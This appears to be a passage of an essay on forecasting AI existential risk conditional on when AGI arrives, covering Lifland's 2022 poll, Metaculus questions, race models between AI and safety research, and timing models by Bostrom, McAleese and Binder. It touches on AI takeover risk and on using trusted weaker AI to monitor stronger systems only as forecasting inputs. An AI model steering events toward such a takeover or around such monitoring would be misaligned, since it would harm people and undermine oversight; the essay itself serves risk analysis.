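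Brackets can also be too narrow. A forecaster who has to give a separate risk for each of the next 25 years will probably make up a smooth line, and the 25 numbers will contain no more information than five would. Conditional judgements are also harder than ordinary ones, and *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* says there is essentially no research on which kinds people make most reliably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. With inputs this rough, about five brackets is a sensible start. The forecaster can then split any bracket that has a lot of probability and in which the risk changes quickly with the arrival date.

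Using single dates, as the extension method does, avoids averaging inside a bracket, but the forecaster has to fill in the curve between the dates. SHELF has software applications for both approaches, one for a first quantity that varies continuously, like a date, and another for a first quantity with separate categories, which is closer to brackets.

### Lifland's five brackets

Eli Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, tried the bracket method in public in September 2022. Posting as elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, Lifland wrote that he knew of no earlier survey asking how AI risk varies with timelines. He invited users of the EA Forum and the related forum LessWrong to give the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, given AGI in each of five periods. Each period begins and ends on 1 January. His own answers, which he called very rough, were:

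| Arrival of AGI | Probability of arrival | Risk given arrival then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Lifland had put the overall risk at about 50% before giving these numbers, and noted that the total was consistent with that. This agreement is a weak test, because the total is an average of the bracket risks and had to fall between 45% and 65% for any arrival distribution that adds up to 100%. Lifland also described the bracket risks as a translation of views he had just set out, the first of which was the 50% estimate. They fall in five-point steps around 50%, so the total was likely to be close to it.

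The last row has the most influence on the total but is the least precise, because it assigns a single risk to every date from 2060 onwards, a range that holds 38% of the probability. The five arrival probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "never". If 8 of the 38 points belonged to futures without AGI, the total would drop by 8% × 45% = 3.6 points, to about 47%.

A commenter, Roddy MacSween, asked which definition of AGI Lifland was using, and the thread contains no answer. In reply to another comment, Lifland said he wasn't confident that the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, especially under a weak definition of AGI. A weaker definition would probably also have moved his arrival dates earlier, so both columns depend on the definition.

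### Asking for the total first or last

Lifland gave the total first. The advantage is that the forecaster can compare the calculated total with an overall probability stated before seeing any brackets. A forecaster who adds up the products first will probably just repeat the sum as an "overall judgement". But the stated total can also act as an anchor. The forecaster may choose bracket risks that produce that total, perhaps without noticing, and then take the agreement as confirmation.

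One person working alone can reduce the problem by writing down the total, waiting a few days, and then answering the brackets out of date order without looking back. A survey can do better by randomly assigning half of the respondents to give the total first and the other half to give it last. If the bracket answers differ between the halves, the order is influencing them. If the bracket answers are much the same in both halves, and totals given first are usually close to the calculated ones, that agreement is stronger evidence that respondents' views are consistent.

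When the two totals disagree, either could be wrong. If a forecaster says 10% overall but the brackets add up to 22%, the 10% may be a figure they have repeated out of habit since AGI seemed far away. Or they may have exaggerated the risk of early arrival because one vivid scenario came to mind. It then helps to show the forecaster which bracket contributes most and ask whether they believe both the probability they gave for AGI arriving in that bracket and the risk of catastrophe they gave if it does.

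SHELF facilitators similarly show experts the distribution that follows from their answers, point out its less obvious consequences and let them change their minds. In the asthma workshop, the fitted model showed the experts as more certain about the drug's effect on attacks when its effect on the blood cells was small, and less certain when it was large. The facilitator pointed this out, and the experts accepted it as a fair picture of their views. In a forecast of long-term illness that O'Hagan describes, the experts rejected the first fitted curve because it was too symmetrical. A forecaster who changes an entry should record the old value and the reason, since otherwise the revision may just be a way of getting back to a familiar total.

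### Flat, steep and rising curves

About 40 people answered each of the thread's questions, and the poll displayed their names. These are some of the curves, with the median for each bracket:

| Forecaster | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quintin Pope | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Habryka | 92% | 92% | 89% | 87% | no answer |
| tamera | 75% | 67% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
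| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| sbowman | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| matthew.vandermerwe | 28% | 36% | no answer | no answer | 63% |
| Median | 86% | 72% | 65% | 45% | 31–34% |

Pope and Habryka disagree enormously about the risk, but both curves are nearly flat, so changing either person's timeline would hardly change the total as long as the probability that AGI never arrives stayed the same. The user tamera's curve is so steep that the overall probability could be close to 70% or close to 10%, depending on when AGI is likely to arrive.

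Most people thought later arrival was safer. Of the 31 who answered all five questions, 30 gave a lower risk for the last bracket than for the first, and 27 never raised the risk from one bracket to the next. The exceptions show that the method doesn't force the risk to fall over time. The user sbowman's risk falls until the 2030s and then rises to its highest point, and matthew.vandermerwe more than doubled the risk between the first bracket and the last. Neither answer is inconsistent, and there are arguments for both rising and falling curves.

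The medians leave out second votes. Kokotajlo voted from accounts on both forums, not realising that they shared one poll, and gave the same five answers each time. Two other accounts, Sharmake and Sharmake Farah, almost certainly belong to one person. Their answers are identical for the first two brackets and within seven points for the next two, but for arrival after 2060 one account gave 40% and the other 21%. The median for that last bracket is 34% if the higher answer is kept and 31% if the lower one is. Removing the extra votes changes no median by more than about three points.

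If the two accounts belong to the same person, that person gave 40% on one occasion and 21% on another, and so doesn't have a precise view of the risk after 2060. A single case can't show how consistent forecasters are, but a survey could measure this just by repeating one question a few weeks later. If a person's answers for two brackets differ by less than their answers to the same question vary over time, the difference shouldn't count as evidence about the shape of their curve.

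The medians also don't represent AI experts in general. The voters were forum users who chose to take part, and not everyone answered every question, so each median comes from a slightly different group. Including only the 31 people who answered all five questions changes each median by three points or less. The poll also displayed names and answers publicly, which is a bigger concern because earlier answers could have influenced later voters. SHELF, by contrast, has experts write down their answers separately before any discussion.

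### The Metaculus version

In October 2022 Kokotajlo announced in the thread a new version of Lifland's question, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). It has almost the same brackets, except that the last one ends in 2099. In late 2025 the forecasts were:

| Arrival of AGI | Risk |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to 2024 | 50% |
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
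| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% |

These figures are much lower than the thread's medians, but they fall over time in a similar way. The biggest drop, from 50% to 28%, comes at 2030. The question resolves in January 2125. If a catastrophe must also happen by then to count, some that follow late arrivals are excluded, but that can't explain most of the fall. If the median lag between arrival and catastrophe is ten years, 82% of the catastrophes that follow an arrival at the end of 2099 would still happen before the deadline, as would almost 99% of those that follow an arrival in early 2060.

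Forecasting sites normally encourage honesty by scoring predictions once the answer is known, but that hardly works here. Adults who made forecasts in 2022 can't expect to live to see them scored in 2125. At most one of the five conditions can come true, so at least four of the five forecasts will never get a meaningful score. And if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be alive to score any of them.

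The last problem actually rewards low forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is p, reports q, and pays a penalty equal to the squared error. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p, so honesty is the best policy. If a catastrophe leaves nobody to collect the penalty, the first term disappears. The forecaster then minimises (1 − p)q², and the best report is 0% whatever p is.

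Forecasts of 50% suggest that people on Metaculus are not following this incentive, and most are probably saying what they think. But in that case, the site corrects their errors no better than an opinion poll does. The 50% risk forecast for arrival before 2025 was still on the site in late 2025, when that period was over and nobody had a reason to update it.

Prediction markets have the same weakness. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI doom markets* points out that many traders can't benefit if such a market resolves "yes", and concludes that these markets work as polls weighted by play money. Long waits are a problem even for harmless questions. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that it isn't worth locking up money for ten years.

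### Other ways of asking

Some forecasting questions count their deadline from the day AGI arrives. In late 2025, 142 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 2% chance of yes to *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Unlike a calendar deadline, this gives a catastrophe the same five years to happen whether AGI arrives early or late. The question leaves out slower catastrophes and disempowerment, so the 2% doesn't contradict the much higher figures for existential risk. Asking the question separately for several ranges of arrival dates would show how the estimated risk of a fast extinction changes with the date.

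In April 2025 the prediction site Manifold listed a market called "Doom if AGI by 2040?" at 45%. Its title describes a date-bounded conditional. Someone with two such numbers and the matching arrival probabilities can recover the risk for the period between the two dates. The forecaster in the worked example has a 40% risk given arrival by 2035, a 28.6% risk given arrival by 2050, and arrival probabilities of 30% and 70%. The risk for 2036–2050 is therefore

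(70% × 28.6% − 30% × 40%) ÷ (70% − 30%) = 20%

Subtraction magnifies small errors. If the forecaster had rounded 28.6% up to 30%, the answer would have been 22.5%. Asking about each bracket directly is safer, and the questions are probably easier to answer.

The February 2026 summit survey asked for AGI timelines and an overall risk, but not for the risk at different arrival dates. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, though the correlation between expected year and risk was weak (−0.25). This correlation is little evidence of how any one person's risk estimate depends on the arrival date. Even if every respondent thought the risk was the same for all arrival dates, the correlation could appear because people who worry more about AI also expect AGI sooner. The survey's 2100 deadline could also produce it, because a late arrival leaves less time for a catastrophe before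 the deadline.

Anyone who repeats Lifland's exercise now needs new brackets. The first is already in the past, and the 2030–2040 bracket is too wide for people who put much of their probability there. Lifland and Kokotajlo both shortened their timelines again in 2026, according to AI Futures, the forecasting group they work with. For a forecaster who expects AGI around 2033, a reasonable set would be 2027–2029, 2030–2032, 2033–2036, 2037–2050, after 2050 and never.

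## Why the risk may depend on when the technology arrives

Most respondents to Lifland's poll gave lower risks for later arrival dates. The usual reason is that a later arrival gives researchers longer to learn how to make AI safe. How much the extra time helps depends on how quickly their methods improve, and several writers have drawn curves based on their guesses about this.

### A race between AI and safety methods

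The simplest model is a race. Suppose that safety methods will become adequate at some unknown date, and let H(t) be the probability that they are adequate by time t. If transformative AI arrives before then, catastrophe follows with probability c. If it arrives afterwards, there is no catastrophe. The risk curve is

r(t) = c × (1 − H(t))

Suppose c = 60% and the median wait is 15 years. If researchers have the same chance of success each year until they succeed, the probability that the methods are still inadequate halves every 15 years. The risk is then about 48% if the technology arrives after 5 years, 30% if it arrives after 15 years, and 15% if it arrives after 30 years.

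The shape of H matters as well as its median. *Safety timelines* (Apart Research, 2022) used a bell curve centred on 2037, then 15 years away, with a standard deviation of ten years. The date came from a meeting of fourteen people in London. Only a few of them had any estimate of when researchers would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. With c still at 60%, this bell curve gives risks of 50%, 30% and 4%. The two versions are nearly the same for the first 15 years, but by year 30 the bell curve leaves only a 7% chance that alignment is unsolved, compared with 25% in the first version.

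Apart Research also allowed for solutions that don't work. It gave a solution a 90% chance of success, which changes the formula to c × (1 − 0.9 × H(t)) and stops the risk from falling below a tenth of c. For c it used about 29%, the average of published p(doom) figures from 24 people. But c is the risk if adequate methods are not ready, and most p(doom) figures already account for the chance that they will be. Using such a figure for c therefore discounts the risk for safety progress twice.

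A commenter on the post objected that it treats the two dates as independent. The formula is correct only if the date AI arrives gives no information about when safety methods become adequate, but the same advances may speed up both. Suppose the median wait for safety methods is 8 years if AI arrives in 5 years, and 25 years if AI arrives in 30. The risks are then 39% and 26%, instead of 48% and 15%, so the risk depends much less on the arrival date.

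### When catastrophe and alignment can come in either order

The deadline for safety research may also fall after arrival. If catastrophe takes 10 years to develop after transformative AI arrives, and safety methods can still prevent it during that time, an arrival in 5 years leaves 15 years for research. This lowers the risk in the first version of the race from 48% to 30%.

An entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI presents a model of this kind. It keeps Carlsmith's chain of steps, assumes that AI arrives before 2070, and gives each step a duration as well as a probability. The outcome depends on which comes first: an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war. The entry simulates this thousands of times, using dates drawn from answers to the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk.

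The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% with the order fixed, as in Carlsmith's version, and 6.7% when the order could vary, about a third lower. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, alignment always comes a few years too late. But individual answers varied widely, and about 20% of respondents expected alignment before catastrophe, so alignment sometimes comes first when the simulation draws dates at random. For example, if both dates follow bell curves with a standard deviation of ten years and medians four years apart, the event with the later median comes first about 39% of the time.

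Part of the one-third reduction comes from other disasters that strike before AI can cause one, rather than from safety research. Those futures are no better for the people in them. The survey respondents may also have already allowed for the chance that researchers solve alignment in time when they estimated the probability of catastrophe. If so, this model discounts for safety progress twice, as Apart Research's does.

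The author also fixed the arrival date at 2024 and then at 2070, and the later date roughly halved the risk. That corresponds to a race in which the chance of failure halves about every 46 years, much more slowly than in the 15-year example.

### How fast the risk falls

McAleese estimated the curve directly, starting with the probability of catastrophe if someone created superintelligent AI in 2022. With no alignment work, the risk might be 90% or more. Ord's 10% estimate for the century assumed a serious effort to reduce the danger. Researchers had done only limited alignment work by 2022, so McAleese chose 50%, between the two figures.

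Several factors speed up or slow the fall in risk. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, which slows later progress, but their numbers are growing. Their work also becomes more relevant as the arrival date approaches, because they can experiment on systems more like the ones that will matter. McAleese guessed that, with these factors combined, the risk falls roughly linearly by one percentage point a year and reaches nearly zero after about 50 years. He called both the starting level and the rate very uncertain.

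McAleese added that the average rate of progress will be linear even if progress is uneven. That isn't enough to justify a straight risk curve. If researchers removed 40 of the 50 points in the first decade and the last 10 over the next forty years, the average would still be one point a year. But the risk for arrival after ten years would be 10%, not the 40% given by the straight line.

The starting level can also change for reasons unrelated to extra research time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. For the new estimate, he assumed that alignment research makes no further progress. If a forecaster starts from 8%, safety work can lower the risk by at most eight points, so a fall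 of one point a year can't continue for more than eight years.

A curve that falls by a constant fraction each year avoids going below zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses one: Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes the risk at launch as a starting risk p₀ that shrinks by a fraction g every year, so that

r(t) = p₀ × (1 − g)^t

This is the same curve as in the first version of the race, where a 15-year median means g is about 4.5%. Bostrom tries starting risks (p₀) from 1% to 99% and yearly reductions (g) from 0% to 99% to see how the best launch date changes, but he doesn't estimate either value. The table below uses one of his combinations, a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year.

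| Curve | At the start | After 5 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, same chance of success every year | 60% | 48% | 30% | 15% |
| Race, bell curve | 56% | 50% | 30% | 4% |
| McAleese | 50% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Bostrom, falling by a tenth a year | 50% | 30% | 10% | 2% |

The second curve starts below 60% because the bell curve gives a 7% chance that safety methods were already adequate, which is a side effect of its shape.

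A forecaster who is unsure about g should average the risks rather than the rates. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by either 1% or 10% of its value each year, with equal probability. After 30 years it is 37% in the first case and 2% in the second, so the average is about 20%. Using the average rate of 5.5% would give only 9%. Accounting for uncertainty about the pace of safety research therefore gives a higher risk at late dates than using a single middle estimate.

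### Research before and after AGI exists

Bostrom also considers a version in which the pace of progress changes. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over, so progress is moderate. Once developers have AGI but haven't yet deployed it widely, researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns.

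If this is right, the risk depends more on how much of the time before deployment comes after AGI is built than on the total time. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, falls by 5% of its value each year before AGI exists, and halves in the first year afterwards. If developers build AGI in ten years and deploy it at once, the risk is about 30%. If they build it in nine years and study it for a year before deploying it, the risk is about 16%. AI transforms the economy at about the same time in both cases, so a curve based only on that date has to average the two risks. A forecaster who thinks the delay between building and deploying AGI matters this much should make it a separate question.

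### Other dangers during the wait

McAleese and Bostrom both wanted to know when superintelligence should arrive, so they had to weigh the benefit of waiting against its drawbacks. McAleese considered the other existential risks humanity would face in the meantime. Some of these, such as asteroid strikes, nuclear war and climate change, accumulate for as long as the world remains vulnerable to them. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put them together at about 0.003% a year, less than a three-hundredth of the one percentage point a year gained from safety research.

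Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks, not counting AI, add up to about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that if these dangers are larger than AI risk or growing, it might be better to create superintelligence sooner, since a well-aligned one could protect against them. But McAleese's test is whether a year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, each year of waiting adds only 0.08 percentage points, so by this test waiting still reduces the total risk. The conclusion could change if a particularly dangerous technology were about to arrive, or once safety research had slowed down a great deal.

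Binder (2021) turned the same comparison into a formula in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If AI risk falls by a constant fraction each year and the background risk of extinction stays the same, humanity's chance of survival is highest if AGI is deployed when the relative yearly gain from safety work equals the background rate. With AI risk falling by 10% a year and a background rate of 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile until AI risk falls to about 1%.

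Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reaches a very different answer from a similar curve. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, when the remaining risk is still about 19%. The answer differs because Bostrom counts the ordinary deaths of people alive today as a harm of waiting. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it goes well, because it could cure ageing. About 2.5% of them would therefore die in each year of delay, losing their chance at a much longer life. Bostrom does not analyse which date would minimise existential risk alone, and says that other important factors also affect which date would be best overall.

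Binder and Bostrom disagree about the best launch date because they count different losses, even when the risk curve, r(t), is the same. A forecaster can therefore use the curve from Bostrom's paper without accepting its conclusion about when to launch. Other dangers mostly fall outside r(t) too. A pandemic that ends civilisation in 2040 prevents AI from arriving in 2050, so it adds to the probability of "never" in the arrival distribution. A war that humanity survives can change r(t), because hostile governments may race to build AI and stop cooperating on safety.

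### Reasons later arrival might not be safer

A common argument for a flatter or rising curve relies on unused hardware. Suppose a law stops companies from training more powerful AI for five years while chips keep improving. When the law ends, companies could use all the improved hardware at once, and AI could advance too suddenly for researchers to study each new level of ability. People call this unused capacity an overhang. McAleese adds that cheap hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including small ones that couldn't afford safety teams.

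AI Impacts replies in *Cruxes for overhang* that a jump can happen only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been. They are unlikely to catch up fully, because companies learn to carry out huge training runs partly by completing smaller ones first. AI products also bring in money, staff and data for further research, and a pause would reduce all three.

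History offers little support for a jump either. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* reports a search of several hundred graphs for cases where an outside event halted a technology's progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest case was the land speed record. It stood still during the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and rose very quickly for two years after a jet-powered car broke it in 1963. Even then it didn't quite return to its earlier trend. Governments rarely lift bans completely, and investors and skilled workers may leave a restricted industry. Chip makers might also improve their products more slowly if AI companies bought fewer of them. But clean examples of a ban followed by full repeal seem to be rare, so the failure to find a jump is only modest evidence that AI would not have one.

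Even a real overhang might not make later arrival more dangerous. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that a pause would do more harm than good from the claim that it would help less than people first think. If only the second claim is true, the risk curve is flatter but does not rise. For the curve to rise, the harm from the jump has to outweigh the benefit of all the safety work done during the pause. The overhang argument also doesn't apply if AI arrives late because chips improved slowly, since there would be no stock of unused hardware.

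Another argument is that later developers may be less careful. Bostrom warns that a pause could move AI work to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret military projects. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, compares futures in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. According to the paper, in the 2045 future China and the United States are about equally likely to be in the lead, and people who work on AI safety probably have less influence over the leading projects than they do now.

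But governments and other institutions would also have longer to notice the danger and pay for research, and Forethought concludes that the risk of an AI takeover is probably lower if AI arrives later. It treats greater Chinese influence mainly as making the future worse if no AI takeover happens, which would raise r(t) only for a forecaster who counts lasting authoritarian rule as a catastrophe. Greater rivalry isn't inevitable either. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would let people see the danger in existing systems.

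A late arrival could also leave less time with strong AI systems. AI Impacts argues that safety research is most valuable shortly before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have powerful models and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Thirty years of stagnation followed by a sudden leap could give researchers less time with such models than ten years of steady progress. But if AI arrives late because progress was slow throughout, they get more time with these models, and society has longer to adapt to weaker systems. A forecaster can allow for this by making the risk depend on the number of years with near-AGI systems instead of the number of years from today.

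Forethought's most convincing argument against its own conclusion is that today's methods may be unusually safe. Current models first learn from human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values and makes it easier to train them to act on those values. AI that arrives in 2045 might come from a different method, such as training a system from scratch to win strategy games. Forethought still thinks the advantages of later arrival probably outweigh this concern. If that is wrong, the risk could be higher for late arrivals even though every extra year of research helps.

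### Why r(t) is not the effect of delay

The argument about training methods concerns the kind of AI that a late arrival would bring. This affects r(t), which averages over all the futures in which AI arrives at time t, because futures with different arrival dates also differ in many other ways. If AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects that a leading American company will have built it and that better software will then improve it very quickly. If this happens in 2045, Forethought expects slower improvement afterwards. When each advance is harder to make, AI takes longer both to arrive and to improve after it arrives.

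Slower improvement is safer partly because developers can use weaker AI systems that they trust to monitor stronger ones, and officials have time to react. It also affects competition. Ord explains in the interview that when progress is steady, a company that is a year behind stays about a year behind. If progress suddenly accelerates, the first company to benefit can gain a lead worth many years, which gives everyone a stronger reason to race. An early arrival is evidence of this more dangerous kind of progress, but a law that postpones the arrival does not necessarily slow the progress that follows.

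A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and AI can arrive only in 2030 or 2045.

| | Chance of arrival in 2030 | Chance of arrival in 2045 | Risk if it arrives in 2030 | Risk if it arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 80% | 15% | 10% |

Four fifths of the arrivals in 2030 involve fast progress, so r(2030) is 80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%. Only a fifth of the arrivals in 2045 do, so r(2045) is 20% × 35% + 80% × 10% = 15%. Between those dates r falls by 20 percentage points, but waiting lowers the risk by only 5 points in either kind of world. The other 15 points come from the smaller share of fast-progress worlds among the 2045 arrivals.

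The two arrival dates are equally likely overall, so the probability of catastrophe is 25%. Now suppose that a treaty postpones every 2030 arrival to 2045 and changes nothing else. The risk falls to 22.5%, the average of 35% and 10%, because half of the worlds still have fast progress. Someone who read r(t) as the effect of delay would wrongly expect it to fall to 15%.

r(t) is still the right curve for calculating the overall probability. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) expects the world to be substantially different if AI arrives in 2035 or later, with changes in international politics, technology, employment and public opinion. For late dates, r(t) should include the effects of all these changes, because leaving them out to isolate the effect of time would give the wrong overall probability.

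The evidence can also make delay look harmful when it helps. In another of Bostrom's models, developers test a finished system, then launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Suppose that half of the possible systems have a 5% risk and pass at once, while the others start with an 80% risk and keep failing, so the developers spend three years reducing the risk to 40%. The curve then rises steeply, from 5% for early launches to 40% for late ones, even though the delay halved the risk of every system that kept failing. Kokotajlo's imagined future, in which a frightening accident leads to a long ban, is similar, because the late arrival is a sign that something has already gone wrong.

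To estimate the effect of a particular delay, researchers have to ask about that delay in their survey. They could ask: "Suppose that AGI would have arrived in 2030, but its developers agree to wait five years before deploying it. How likely is catastrophe, and how likely would it have been without the wait?" They also have to specify how the delay comes about, because different policies could all move the arrival from 2030 to 2035 but leave different levels of risk. Bostrom thinks that a leading company using up its own head start would cause fewer problems than a government ban, which could last too long or exempt the military. An international ban could avoid some of these problems if inspectors could enforce it, but it would be more likely to become permanent.

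## Computing the overall probability and revising it as time passes

To calculate the overall probability, a forecaster needs an arrival distribution as well as a risk curve. Published timelines rarely include a complete distribution. Most give only two or three dates, which may be for a different event from the one in the risk curve.

### Matching the arrival event

The AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo and Lifland work with, forecasts several milestones separately. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a later milestone, at which an AI exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

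AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives median arrival dates for TED-AI, which the group treats as its definition of AGI. The medians are December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. For superintelligence, a forum commenter reported 10th to 90th percentile ranges from the same month of 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. The risk curves from Lifland's 2022 poll and from Metaculus both give the risk if AGI arrives at a certain date, so they should be combined with the TED-AI forecasts, which are the closest match, rather than with the superintelligence ranges.

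Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence follows four years later. *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives four years as the median gap between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields. The Metaculus risk for AGI in 2028 is 50%. A forecaster who instead looks up 2032, the year superintelligence arrives, will get 28% for the same future. Anyone using a superintelligence timeline needs a new risk curve, conditional on the date of superintelligence.

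Timelines can also be conditional. In August 2026 AI Futures announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI progresses "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it down. The group had been unclear about this before, though some members were already assuming it. One of them, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. A forecaster who accepts this figure but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push the milestone past that date would put the overall probability at 75% × 60% = 45%.

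A single published year may not be a median either. *AI 2027* is named after its authors' most likely year, but when it came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so treating it as the median makes the whole timeline too early.

### Filling in the distribution

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Spreading each 25-point increase evenly over the years it covers gives rough estimates for the dates in between. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the probability rises about 3.6 points a year from then until the end of 2034, reaching about 32% by the end of 2029. The same method gives 61% by the end of 2039.

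Alexander attributes the last 25 points partly to a leftover worry that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and gives no dates for them, so the forecaster has to divide them by judgement. The table puts 10 points between 2046 and 2059, 10 points later and 5 points on "never". It then applies the steep curve from Metaculus and Lifland's much flatter one from 2022. The site lists the steep figures under the heading "My Prediction" and does not label them as the community's forecast, so they serve here only as an example of a steep curve.

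| Arrival of AGI | Probability | Steep risk | Product | Flat risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2029 | 32% | 50% | 16.0% | 60% | 19.2% |
| 2030–2039 | 29% | 28% | 8.1% | 55% | 16.0% |
| 2040–2059 | 24% | 16% | 3.8% | 50% | 12.0% |
| 2060 or later | 10% | 15% | 1.5% | 45% | 4.5% |
| Never | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 29% | | 52% |

These totals use Alexander's dates but not his risk estimates, which are conditional on AIs crossing a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross that point will want to eliminate humans. That 20% should be combined with a distribution for the date of the point of no return, for which his median estimate is ten years after AGI.

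The guess about the last 25 points affects the steep curve's total less than the flat curve's. If all 25 points were arrivals between 2046 and 2059, the steep total would be 30%, and if they were all "never", it would be 26%. The same change lowers the flat total from 55% to 42%. The chance that AGI never arrives therefore deserves the most thought from people who believe late arrival is still dangerous, because with the steep curve arrival in 2070 adds hardly more risk than no arrival at all.

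The straight line between percentiles is also a guess, and it affects the total more under the steep curve. Alexander's answers put 25 percentage points of probability between the end of 2027 and the end of 2034, but they don't specify how many of those points come before 2030, when the steep risk drops from 50% to 28%. The total would be 28% if none did and 33% if all did. Asking for the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 would remove this uncertainty. The same question is worth asking about any date at which the risk changes sharply.

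Many forecasters fit a smooth curve instead, but standard curves can misrepresent the tail. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of an Automated Coder were 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. Counting from the start of 2026, these are waits of 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years. A symmetrical bell curve can't fit them, because the median is 5 years after the 10th percentile and 52.5 years before the 90th.

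The usual alternative is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The ratio of the median to the 10th percentile then equals the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median. Lifland's median wait is about 4.3 times his 10th percentile, so a lognormal fitted to those two points would put the 90th percentile at 6.5 × 4.3 = 28 years, in 2054, which is three decades earlier than his own 90th percentile.

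A simple repair is to use a different width on each side of the median. If w is the wait in years and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, then

F = Φ(ln(w ÷ 6.5) ÷ σ)

with σ = 1.14 for waits shorter than 6.5 years and σ = 1.72 for longer ones. This passes through all three of Lifland's points. It gives a 34% chance of arrival by the start of 2030, 67% by 2040 and 83% by 2060. Straight lines through the same points give 30%, 56% and 71%. The difference of about 11 points in 2040 looks serious, but with the steep risk curve the two versions would give totals of 31% and 29%. Choosing the right milestone matters far more than choosing the right curve.

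### How much an earlier timeline changes the total

Lifland's answers to his own poll in September 2022 implied a median for AGI of about 2050, the same as he had stated that July. By January 2026 his median was about 2035. To illustrate the effect of such a change, suppose a forecaster now gives 40% to arrival by the end of 2029, 40% to the 2030s, 12% to 2040–2059 and 8% to later dates. These weights put the median in mid-2032, between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January medians. Like Lifland's in 2022, they assign no probability to AGI never arriving.

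With the flat curve, the total is

40% × 60% + 40% × 55% + 12% × 50% + 8% × 45% = 55.6%

compared with 50.45% on the 2022 timeline. With the steep curve, the total rises from 22% to 34%. The timeline has changed by the same amount in both cases, but it more than doubles the effect to use the steep curve. Probability that moves from after 2060 to before 2030 goes from a risk of 15% to one of 50% on the steep curve, and only from 45% to 60% on the flat one.

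Ordinary revisions have smaller effects. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Moving the whole illustrative timeline that much earlier would add about 1.4 points to the steep total and less than half a point to the flat one.

By comparison, using the wrong milestone can cause a large error. If the forecaster mistakenly used superintelligence dates, each four years later than the AGI dates, almost all the probability before 2030 would move into the 2030s. The steep total would fall from 34% to about 24%, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the future hadn't changed.

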